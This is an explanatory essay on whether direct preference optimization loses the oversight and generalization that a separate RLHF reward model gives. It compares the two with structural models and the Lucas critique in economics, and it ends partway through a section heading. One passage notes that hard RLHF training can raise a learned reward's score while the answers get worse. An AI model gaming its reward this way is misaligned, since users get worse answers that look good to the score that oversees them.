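# Does removing the explicit reward model cost oversight and generalization?

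## How preference training works with and without a reward model

Developers train language models partly on people's comparisons of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate reward model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons in one step. Does skipping the reward model take away something people could inspect and reuse, and do the resulting models perform worse on unfamiliar data?

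A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pre-training on a very large amount of text makes the model good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. Developers usually fine-tune it next on example answers that people wrote, and then adjust it using comparisons between answers, which is called preference training. Both RLHF and DPO keep a frozen copy of the model they start from, called the reference model, and use it to measure how far the new model has changed.

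### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

An item of preference data is a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The labeller prefers an answer that proposes an apology, an explanation and a new date over one that advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

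For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs to compare. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a model of such data has to allow for disagreement. Preferences can also come from another language model or from votes on online comments, as in some of the datasets used in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

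Nearly all of this work turns comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams from their match results. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

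Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to the economics of choice. If a person perceives each answer's value as its reward plus random noise, and picks whichever seems better, the logistic formula follows exactly when the noise has the bell-like Gumbel distribution. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) applied the formula with a similar interpretation to people's choices between short film clips of an agent's behaviour, and described the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments".

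The formula uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The formula also cannot fit circular preferences, where labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pooling the judgements of people with different tastes can produce such loops.

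### RLHF: fit a reward, then train against it

To build an explicit reward model, developers take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and remove its last layer, the one that turns the network's internal representation of a text into token probabilities. In its place they put a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to minimize, on average over the comparisons,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

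where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is logistic regression on score differences. If the preferred answer already scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and pairs in the wrong order therefore dominate the updates. Since the loss ignores the overall level of the scores, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs afterwards so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

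With the reward model frozen, the language model's training begins. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model under training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the reference model's. RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the answers that the new model produces. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same answers. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model puts more probability on answers that the reference model would seldom produce. Beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

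The model writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores the answers, and the training program subtracts the penalty. A reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. The updated model then answers the next batch. Reinforcement learning is used because the score depends on text the model has sampled, and sampling a token is a discrete choice that ordinary gradients cannot pass through.

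No labeller reads these new answers. For this stage, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the scores become less reliable as the answers drift further from those that people compared. Hard training can then raise the score while the answers get worse, which is much of the reason for the penalty.

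### DPO: solve for the reward and substitute

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a fact that earlier work on reinforcement learning had established: the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products, so that the results add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, the model being trained. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

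As a recipe the formula is useless, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and with that many there are some $10^{51}$ answers of just ten tokens. But the formula also works in the other direction. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term now stands by itself and depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains consists of probabilities that a computer can read off two language models. Put this difference into the reward model's loss, with the model under training in the place of $\pi^*$, and the result is the DPO loss:

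$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the same logistic regression to the same comparisons as reward modeling does, but the score is now the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the language model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Fitting the score therefore trains the language model directly. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and each answer in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. Each step then raises the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's, by more when the current scores rank the pair in the wrong order. Training requires no sampling and no second network to fit, but the reference model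 has to stay in memory unless its probabilities are stored.

Restricting the reward to the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ loses nothing in principle. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model, so preference training treats them as equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of this form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against thinking that DPO eliminates reward modelling, since the ratio between the two models fills that role.

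### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and beta is 1.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability times exp(reward) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Best model's probability | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
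| Implicit reward | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |

The third row sums to $Z = 2.793$, and dividing that row by $Z$ gives the fourth. The best model gives C the highest probability but still gives some to the other answers. Its expected reward is 1.35 and its KL divergence is 0.32, so it scores 1.03 on the objective, compared with 0.70 for the reference model. A model that always answered C would get the full reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39. Lowering beta reduces the penalty for departing from the reference model. At a beta of 0.5, the best probabilities become roughly 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

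The implicit rewards can be computed from the two sets of probabilities alone. For C the implicit reward is $\log(0.529/0.2)$, or 0.97; for B and A it is −0.03 and −1.03. These are the original rewards minus 1.03, which is $\log Z$. The one-point gaps are unchanged, so both sets of rewards give the same predictions about choices, such as a 73% probability that a person prefers C to B. Only the absolute level of the rewards is lost, and the comparisons never contained it. The recovery is exact because the model in the example is exactly at the optimum, which real training may not reach. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the match between the two methods also depends on the quality of the reference model.

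### Three differences in one comparison

Researchers who ask whether RLHF or DPO works better usually compare RLHF with PPO to DPO on a fixed dataset. As Ivison and colleagues describe them, these procedures differ in several ways. RLHF with PPO uses an explicit reward, trains on on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just produced, and updates the model by reinforcement learning. DPO uses an implicit reward, trains on a fixed collection of answers, and makes a supervised update on pairs with known labels. If PPO performs better, any of these differences could be the reason.

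The kind of reward is the easiest factor to isolate. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) train an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The two differ only in how they compute the reward. The explicit reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of the finished text, while the implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Researchers can therefore compare how well the two rank answers without training a chatbot against either.

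DPO usually trains on fixed data, but it doesn't have to. In online DPO, the current model writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the model takes a DPO step on that pair. The judge is often an explicit reward model, so a method called DPO may still use one. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the ordinary DPO loss in which the model samples new answers and scores them with its own implicit reward instead of a separate reward model.

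| Method | Source of the scores or labels | Data | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Explicit reward model | On-policy | Reinforcement learning |
| DPO | Existing comparisons | Fixed | Supervised |
| Online DPO | A judge, often an explicit reward model | On-policy | Supervised |
| Ultra-DPO | Existing comparisons and the implicit reward | Both | Both |

He et al. think that the usual contrast between explicit and implicit rewards obscures who or what judges the answers. People can label every pair in a fixed dataset, but when the model writes new answers, either people have to label those too or a learned model has to score them. Training on the model's own new answers (on-policy data) therefore nearly always involves a learned judge.

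An experiment at Meta shows how much the confusion matters. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways on prompts from real conversations. Every method used the same explicit reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score answers. They then measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a standard competitor. The starting model won 27.3% of the time. DPO reached 53.2% when trained on answers the starting model had generated in advance, and 83.1% when trained on answers sampled afresh at every step. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average of a group, reached 75.2% on fresh samples.

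Switching from fixed to fresh answers, with the loss and the reward model unchanged, raised the score by about 30 points. Switching from a supervised to a reinforcement learning update lowered it by about 8 points, though GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 on another test, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. These results come from one small model and one reward model, so I would not rely on the exact sizes of the differences. But the weak result of fixed-data DPO here cannot be due to a missing reward model, because Athene-RM-8B had ranked those answers too.

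In the summarization experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used DPO in both arms, so the update rule was the same. One arm trained on the original comparisons and the other on fresh samples ranked by an explicit reward model. The researchers also proved that the two routes lead to the same model if the reward model and the language model can express exactly the same set of rewards and training finds the true optimum. This holds for any number of comparisons, so a shortage of data cannot by itself explain a gap between the routes in practice. They hypothesize that, where checking an answer is easier than producing one, a simple reward is easier to learn from the comparisons than a good language model is.

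### Unfamiliar data, inspection and reuse

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Razin and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a token-level shift, the answers are worded differently but keep their meaning. To create one, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase test answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons, or translate them into French or Spanish. In a domain shift, the task itself changes, as when a reward trained on chat has to rank solutions to mathematics problems or pieces of code. The type of shift depends on both the training and test data. For a reward trained on mathematics, a different set of mathematics problems is a token-level shift, and the chat answers are a domain shift.

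*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) divides distribution shifts differently, by whether the prompts or the responses have changed. In a prompt shift, the prompts are new. For example, the paper's reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then had to judge summaries of news articles. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the responses. RLHF itself causes a response shift, because the language model changes with every update while the reward model that scores its responses stays frozen. Online DPO causes the same shift for its judge.

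A model may cope with a distribution shift when ranking answers written by others but not when writing its own, or vice versa. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang et al., 2024) found that training on fixed data made models better at telling the preferred answer from the rejected one but worse at generating answers, while online training had the reverse effect. Ranking accuracy and the quality of the trained model therefore need separate tests.

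A reward is inspectable to the extent that people can test it separately from the model it helps to train. They can submit a prompt with any answer and compare the score with their own judgment, or lengthen the answer without improving it and see whether the score rises. With an explicit reward model, they can do this before the language model's training begins. Anyone who has the probabilities from both the trained model and the reference model can run the same tests on an implicit reward, but there is no score to examine until DPO has changed the language model. Both kinds of reward return only a number, without reasons.

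A reward is reusable if it can be used outside the training run that produced it, without new comparisons, to train another language model, choose the best of several samples, or label pairs in a new subject. In a typical case, Lanchantin and colleagues applied Athene-RM-8B, an openly available reward model, to their own Llama model. An implicit reward can also label another model's answers if the reference model is still available along with the trained one.

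## Structural and reduced-form models in economics, and the Lucas critique

Economists have argued for decades about whether predicting people's behaviour requires an estimate of what they want. A structural model estimates the preferences and constraints that produce behaviour. A reduced-form model summarizes how behaviour varies with circumstances, without estimating preferences. To predict car sales under a new tax, a reduced-form economist might fit past sales to past tax rates, incomes and fuel prices. A structural economist would estimate how much households will pay for a newer car, model the used-car market, and compute what they would buy under the new tax.

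The meaning of "structural" has changed, as Heckman (2010) points out in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. The Cowles Commission, a research group that developed much of the theory, called a relationship structural if it stayed the same under some class of policy changes. Today the word usually means only that a model's economics are explicit and that it has parameters to estimate. A model built from preferences and constraints can therefore be structural in the modern sense and still fail under a new policy. Much of the dispute over structural models is about how often that happens.

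### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models of the whole economy to advise governments. In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that these models could not do the job. He wrote their common form as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ contains the things that the government or other outside forces set, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock. The vector $\theta$ holds the estimated coefficients, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, economists put a new path for $x$ into the model, kept $\theta$ at its estimated value, and compared the results.

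Lucas objected to keeping $\theta$ fixed. The coefficients summarize the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on expectations. Households decide how much to spend partly by what they expect to earn, and firms decide how much to invest partly by the taxes they expect to pay. A new government policy changes those expectations, and people revise their decisions, so relations estimated under the old policy may fail under the new one. This objection is known as the Lucas critique.

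Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well over a few quarters. But he noticed that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, ignored data from before 1947, and shifted an equation's intercept whenever its forecasts had missed in the same direction several times in a row. This suggested to him that the coefficients were drifting. A model with slowly drifting coefficients can predict the next quarter accurately and still be useless for evaluating a policy that will last ten years. If that is right, a good forecasting record under the old policy is no evidence that the model will be accurate under a new one.

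Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms, and he pointed in particular to a 1953 chapter by Jacob Marschak of the Cowles Commission. Marschak had also asked when a forecaster needs to know the structure at all, a question that economists have since taken up again.

### How a coefficient can mislead

The easiest case is household spending. Lucas used a theory developed by Milton Friedman and John Muth, in which a household spends its permanent income: the constant yearly amount that is worth as much today as the whole stream of income it expects. Suppose a household's income unexpectedly rises by one dollar. It expects to keep $\rho$ (rho) dollars of the increase next year, $\rho^2$ the year after, and so on. If it discounts the future at the interest rate $r$, the gain is worth

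$$1 + \frac{\rho}{1+r} + \frac{\rho^2}{(1+r)^2} + \dots = \frac{1+r}{1+r-\rho}$$

A constant dollar a year, starting now, is worth $(1+r)/r$. Dividing the first value by the second gives the rise in permanent income, and so in spending:

$$\text{extra spending per dollar} = \frac{r}{1+r-\rho}$$

At an interest rate of 5%, the response depends enormously on how long the extra income lasts.

| Persistence of the income change (rho) | Extra spending per dollar |
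|---|---|
| 0 (gone next year) | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 1 (permanent) | 1.00 |

An economist who has only seen income changes with a persistence of 0.5 regresses spending on these changes and finds that households spend nine cents of each extra dollar. More years of the same data make her estimate more precise. Then the government introduces a permanent payment of 1,000 dollars a year to each household. Her regression predicts 91 dollars of extra spending per household, but the true figure is 1,000. Households' preferences and the interest rate are the same as before. Only the persistence of the income has changed, and the coefficient of 0.09 depended on the old persistence.

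An economist with the structural formula can put in the new persistence and get the right answer, provided that households also know about it. If they assume that the payment will fade like earlier windfalls, they will keep spending nine cents per dollar until they learn otherwise, and until then the regression will predict their spending better than the formula. Lucas accepted this limitation. He saw no way to forecast, with either kind of model, how people react when a government deliberately fools them, and he concluded that policy makers who want to predict citizens' responses must be open with them about the policy.

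Lucas also estimated how badly an existing study might have gone wrong. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated how much an investment tax credit would raise firms' purchases of equipment, implicitly assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. Governments often want such a credit to be temporary, because a firm that expects it to disappear has a reason to buy now. Using Hall and Jorgenson's figures for the cost of capital (14%) and depreciation (15%), Lucas found that a frequent but always temporary credit would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. Lucas acknowledged that slower adjustment by firms would reduce these ratios somewhat.

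His third example was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, a producer sees the price of her own product rise and cannot tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. She produces more in case demand has grown. Unexpected inflation therefore raises output, and an economist studying years of stable average inflation will find a seemingly dependable trade-off. But if the government raises average inflation permanently, producers come to expect it, and the gain in output vanishes.

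The slope of the curve isn't dependable either. How strongly producers respond to a price change depends on the share of price variance that comes from changes in relative prices. If relative prices and the general price level have equal variance, the share is a half. If the general level has nine times the variance, the share is a tenth, and producers disregard most of any price change they see. A government that makes demand more volatile therefore gets less extra output from the same amount of unexpected inflation.

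### What structural models can predict

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys structural work on sequences of choices and the parallel attempts in machine learning to infer rewards from behaviour. Rawat and Rust write that a reduced-form model is enough if a policy has varied sufficiently in the past. Economists can then treat the policy as one more explanatory variable and predict the effect of changing it again. Denmark's tax on new cars, for example, had not varied enough. It had long been one of the highest in the world, so the records contained little about how Danes would behave under a much lower one.

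Gillingham and colleagues, whose study Rawat and Rust describe, therefore estimated a structural model of how Danes own and trade cars. They recovered consumers' preferences from choices made under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. According to the model, Denmark could raise more revenue from cars, lower carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off by cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel. Even with plentiful data, a regression of sales on tax rates could not have supported the conclusion that most citizens would be better off, because that depends on their preferences. All three results are computed, so they are only as reliable as the estimated preferences and the model of the car market.

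Structural models also let economists predict the effect of one kind of change from the effects of another. Heckman's example is the decision to go to college. If people enrol when the expected gain in earnings exceeds the cost, then a thousand dollars off tuition should have the same effect on enrolment as a thousand dollars added to the gain. Cameron and Taber used this reasoning, which lets economists use past variation in tuition to predict how enrolment would respond to a change in the returns to college, even if those returns have never changed before.

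Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested this sort of reasoning in 2006. Mexico had introduced payments to poor families who kept their children in school, and had chosen at random which villages would get them first. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of parents' decisions using only families who received no payment. These families differed in how much a child could earn by working. The wages a child gives up are a cost of schooling, so a subsidy should act like a lower wage. They then predicted the effect of the payments and compared it with the experimental results. Heckman counts the study among those in which a structural model came close to experimental results. The method assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of forgone wages, which no one can confirm from data on unsubsidized families alone.

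### Whether the assumptions are credible

Successes like this have been less common than the Cowles economists hoped. Even Heckman, one of the best-known defenders of the structural approach, called its empirical record mixed at best in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999), and wrote that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters. Estimates often changed a great deal with the assumed shape of an equation or the assumed distribution of unobserved factors. He later described published estimates of how taxes and wages affect people's hours of work as "sometimes absurd".

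The consumption formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that 30% of households spend every extra dollar at once, while the rest follow the formula with an interest rate of 5%. With a persistence of 0.5, the average response is 0.36. An economist who assumes that everyone follows the formula can match this number exactly by concluding that households discount the future at 29% a year. The two models fit the observed responses equally well, however many observations there are. But if persistence rises to 0.9, the correct model predicts a response of 0.53, while the economist's model predicts 0.74.

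Economists call this an identification problem because even unlimited data could not single out one value of what they are estimating. One observed response cannot determine both the discount rate and the share of households who spend immediately. The economist gets a definite answer only by assuming that the share is zero. That assumption also makes her model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

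Robert LaLonde's 1986 study did much to turn economists away from structural methods. He knew from a randomized job-training programme roughly how much the training had changed people's earnings. He set the experimental control group aside, compared the trainees with people from ordinary surveys, and applied the usual statistical corrections for differences between the two groups. Economists widely took the study to show that these corrections could not recover the experimental answer. Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that many such comparisons had skipped the obvious check of whether a model fits the data from before the programme began. When they discarded the models that failed, the remaining ones came close to the experimental result. The check helps, but it catches only errors that already show up before the programme, and an economist without an experiment cannot detect the others.

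Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, drew a different lesson from this history. They attributed the improvement in empirical work to research design, meaning real experiments or natural ones, in which some accident of law or geography causes similar people to be treated differently. The source of the variation in such a study is clear, and researchers have to argue openly that it supports a causal reading. Angrist and Pischke thought that an older remedy, reporting how results change with the assumptions, had been useful but had not changed practice very much. They urged economists who study the macroeconomy or industries to adopt design-based research, which was still rare in those fields.

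Michael Keane replied in 2010 that every empirical study rests on assumptions about behaviour, and that structural economists at least write theirs down. Heckman agrees, and gives the example of a randomized trial that cautious people decline to enter. The trial measures the effect on those who took part, and estimating the effect on everyone else requires an assumption about them. He also separates three tasks: measuring what a policy did where someone tried it, predicting what it would do elsewhere, and predicting the effect of a policy that nobody has tried. A clean experiment is very good for the first, but Heckman thinks it is no help with the last, which he says economists have to attempt every day.

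The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Angrist and Pischke are right that writing an assumption down does not make it true. But predicting the effects of a future policy still requires assumptions, even after a well-designed experiment on a past one.

A policy might also change people's preferences. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) illustrates this with a fuel tax. Drivers buy less fuel because it costs more, as any demand model would predict. They may also save in case the tax signals hard times, come to care more about the environment, or join a boycott that grows as angry drivers talk to one another. A structural model with rational expectations can handle the precautionary saving. If it treats tastes and social norms as fixed, though, it will miss the other responses, and its estimated preferences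 will fail under the new policy for much the same reason as the coefficients Lucas criticized.

### Tests of stability

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker adopted a much tougher policy against inflation, which gave economists a chance to see how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* examined two relationships that ought to have shifted. The relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates shifted substantially, but the Phillips curve showed little direct effect until at least 1982. One plausible reason is that bond traders update their expectations every day, while wages and prices adjust slowly. A reduced-form relation may therefore break almost at once after a policy change or last for several years, depending on whose behaviour it describes.

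Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested the kind of model that was supposed to solve the problem Lucas raised. They took models of the American economy in which people form rational expectations about the future, and checked whether the estimated parameters stayed stable across known changes in monetary policy. Some of these forward-looking models were less stable than older backward-looking equations, which also fitted the data better. The tests show that specifying preferences and expectations is not enough to make a model structural in the Cowles sense. They don't refute Lucas's logic, since a model with the wrong preferences will also have unstable parameters.

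Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* that Lucas treated a difficult problem, estimating a policy's effects when the policy responds to the economy, as an impossible one, and that building models up from individual decisions did not remove the difficulty. The charge is fair to some of his language, since he wrote that simulations with existing models could "in principle, provide no useful information" about alternative policies. But it is less fair to his paper as a whole, because he also said there that economists could forecast the effects of stable, well-understood rules.

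Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, ran a much more controlled comparison using eight simulated economies. Each was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the standard kind of structural model in macroeconomics. Xu trained five kinds of statistical model, from a linear regression to a transformer, to predict the next quarter from the current state of the economy and the incoming shocks. Xu trained them on data generated under one policy rule and tested them under another. The table gives the range of errors across the five, in standard deviations of the original training data.

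| Change of policy | Trained under the old policy only | Trained under many policies |
|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 0.7 to 2.9 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 3.3 to 5.7 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 12.9 to 18.9 | 0.03 to 0.72 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

Errors on familiar data had been between about 0.004 and 0.08, so three of these policy changes made the predictions far worse. The fourth, in which the central bank fights inflation harder, did not, because it keeps the economy closer to normal conditions, which were well represented in the training data. The other three moved the economy into conditions that the training data did not cover. This suggests that much of the added error in the benchmark came from unfamiliar conditions, and less from the changed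 expectations that Lucas emphasized, although the experiment does not separate the two.

The right-hand column shows that the same statistical models, which don't represent preferences, did well when trained on the same amount of data from a range of policies, as one would expect from Rawat and Rust's condition. A real economy rarely offers such a range, and Xu argues for structural models on the grounds that they can generate it artificially. The structural models have to be good, however. In the economy with the spending change, a simplified structural model, accurate only near normal conditions, had an error of about 0.80 when shocks were five times their usual size, while a small neural network trained on ordinary data had an error of about 0.37.

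The benchmark has two large gaps, which Xu acknowledges. The policies in the broad training set spanned the ones in the test, so the models never had to predict a new kind of policy. Xu also did not try broad training data from a source without economic structure, which might have worked just as well. Structural models also generated all the test data, so their assumptions were true by construction. In a real economy, those assumptions might be wrong in exactly the conditions nobody has observed.

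### Estimating only what a decision requires

Heckman summarizes an idea from Marschak's 1953 chapter as Marschak's maxim: for many decisions, economists don't need every parameter of a structural model, only some combination of them that stays the same under the policies being considered. The combination is often much easier to estimate than its parts. In the consumption example, a government that plans another temporary payment like the earlier ones needs only the figure of 0.09. It can ignore the interest rate, the households' patience and the share who spend at once, though all of these would matter for a payment that lasts longer.

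Heckman's own example is also college. A government considering a slightly larger subsidy wants to know how much college would benefit the people who would enroll because of it. The traditional method estimates everyone's costs and their earnings with and without a degree, then calculates the answer from these. Heckman instead estimates the average gain directly for people on the margin of enrolling. This takes fewer assumptions, and other researchers can check it more easily. But the estimate is of little use for predicting the effects of free college for all, which would draw in people far from the present margin.

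Eric Leeper and Tao Zha, and Christopher Sims and Zha, studied a version of the same idea for central banks, in which the bank sets interest rates a little differently from what its usual rule would imply. People treat each deviation as a surprise and go on expecting the old rule, so the old coefficients still apply. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, explains that this stops being true after a long run of large surprises in the same direction, because people will start to treat them as a new rule.

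The limit is easy to reach. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) calculated the best path for American interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006, using only data available at the time. To follow that path through policy surprises, the Federal Reserve would have had to deliver large shocks quarter after quarter. Kitagawa and Martinalli themselves find it hard to believe that people would have kept being surprised.

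Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf found conditions under which economists can evaluate a larger, announced change of rule without a full structural model. People's behavior must depend on the policy rule only through the path they expect the policy instrument, such as the interest rate, to take. The economy must also be roughly linear, so that the effects of separate shocks add up. The economist needs measurements of how the economy responds to several different policy shocks, including news about future policy. She then combines these shocks to reproduce the path that the new rule would bring about, and adds up the measured responses.

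The household from before shows why this works. At an interest rate of 5%, it spends 4.8 cents more today if it receives a one-time dollar this year. News of a single dollar next year raises today's spending by 4.5 cents, and news of one the year after raises it by 4.3 cents. An economist who has measured all these responses separately can predict the effect of a permanent payment of a dollar a year without knowing anything about interest rates or permanent income. She adds the whole series and gets one dollar, which is correct. For a payment that lasts two years, she adds the first two numbers and gets 9.3 cents. The regression with its single coefficient of 0.09 failed because it had measured the response to only one pattern of income.

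This approach requires a great deal of evidence. Few economies have clean measurements of how people react to news about policy at every horizon. Kitagawa and Martinalli had only three such shocks to build an eight-quarter path, so they could control the expected path only at certain points. The condition on behaviour can also fail, as it does in Lucas's Phillips curve. Producers there respond less to price changes when the general price level is more volatile, so a rule that alters this volatility will change their behaviour even if they expect the same path.

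## The case for keeping a separate reward model

Rawat and Rust distinguish a person's decision rule, which gives their choice in each situation, from the preferences behind it. They call the rule reduced-form and the preferences structural. They draw the same distinction in machine learning, where imitation learning copies an expert's behaviour directly, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the behaviour and then trains an agent to pursue it. For a language model, the reward is the structural object, and the trained model is a decision rule computed from it for one reference model, one beta and one set of prompts. On this view, a developer who keeps only the trained model may be unable to work out the right rule for new conditions, just as an economist with only a regression may be unable to predict how people will respond to a new tax.

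Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard models of choice in economics and machine learning are identical. Economists assume that random noise affects how much a person values each option, while machine-learning researchers assume that the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. When the noise and the bonus are on the same scale, both assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities. Economists' results about what choices reveal therefore apply to inferred rewards too.

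Ng and Russell argued in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a decision rule does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their stronger claim, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In chess, for example, a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw fits on one line, while a decision rule needs a move for every position. If a rule change abolished castling, the same reward would still be correct, but many of those moves would be wrong.

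The rewards in RLHF are not short, since an explicit reward model can have as many parameters as the model it trains. The relevant claim is that rewards are transferable, meaning that the reward should stay the same when circumstances change, even if it takes billions of parameters to represent.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme based on separating what an agent should achieve from how to achieve it, as the two stages of RLHF do. A person can then judge the result of a game of Go without knowing which moves won it, and developers can later use a more capable agent in the same setup. If the agent misbehaves, they can examine separately whether the reward or the agent caused the problem.

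The programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, unless the user also wants an explanation. They also say that success is not guaranteed.

### A simulated ant with two disabled legs

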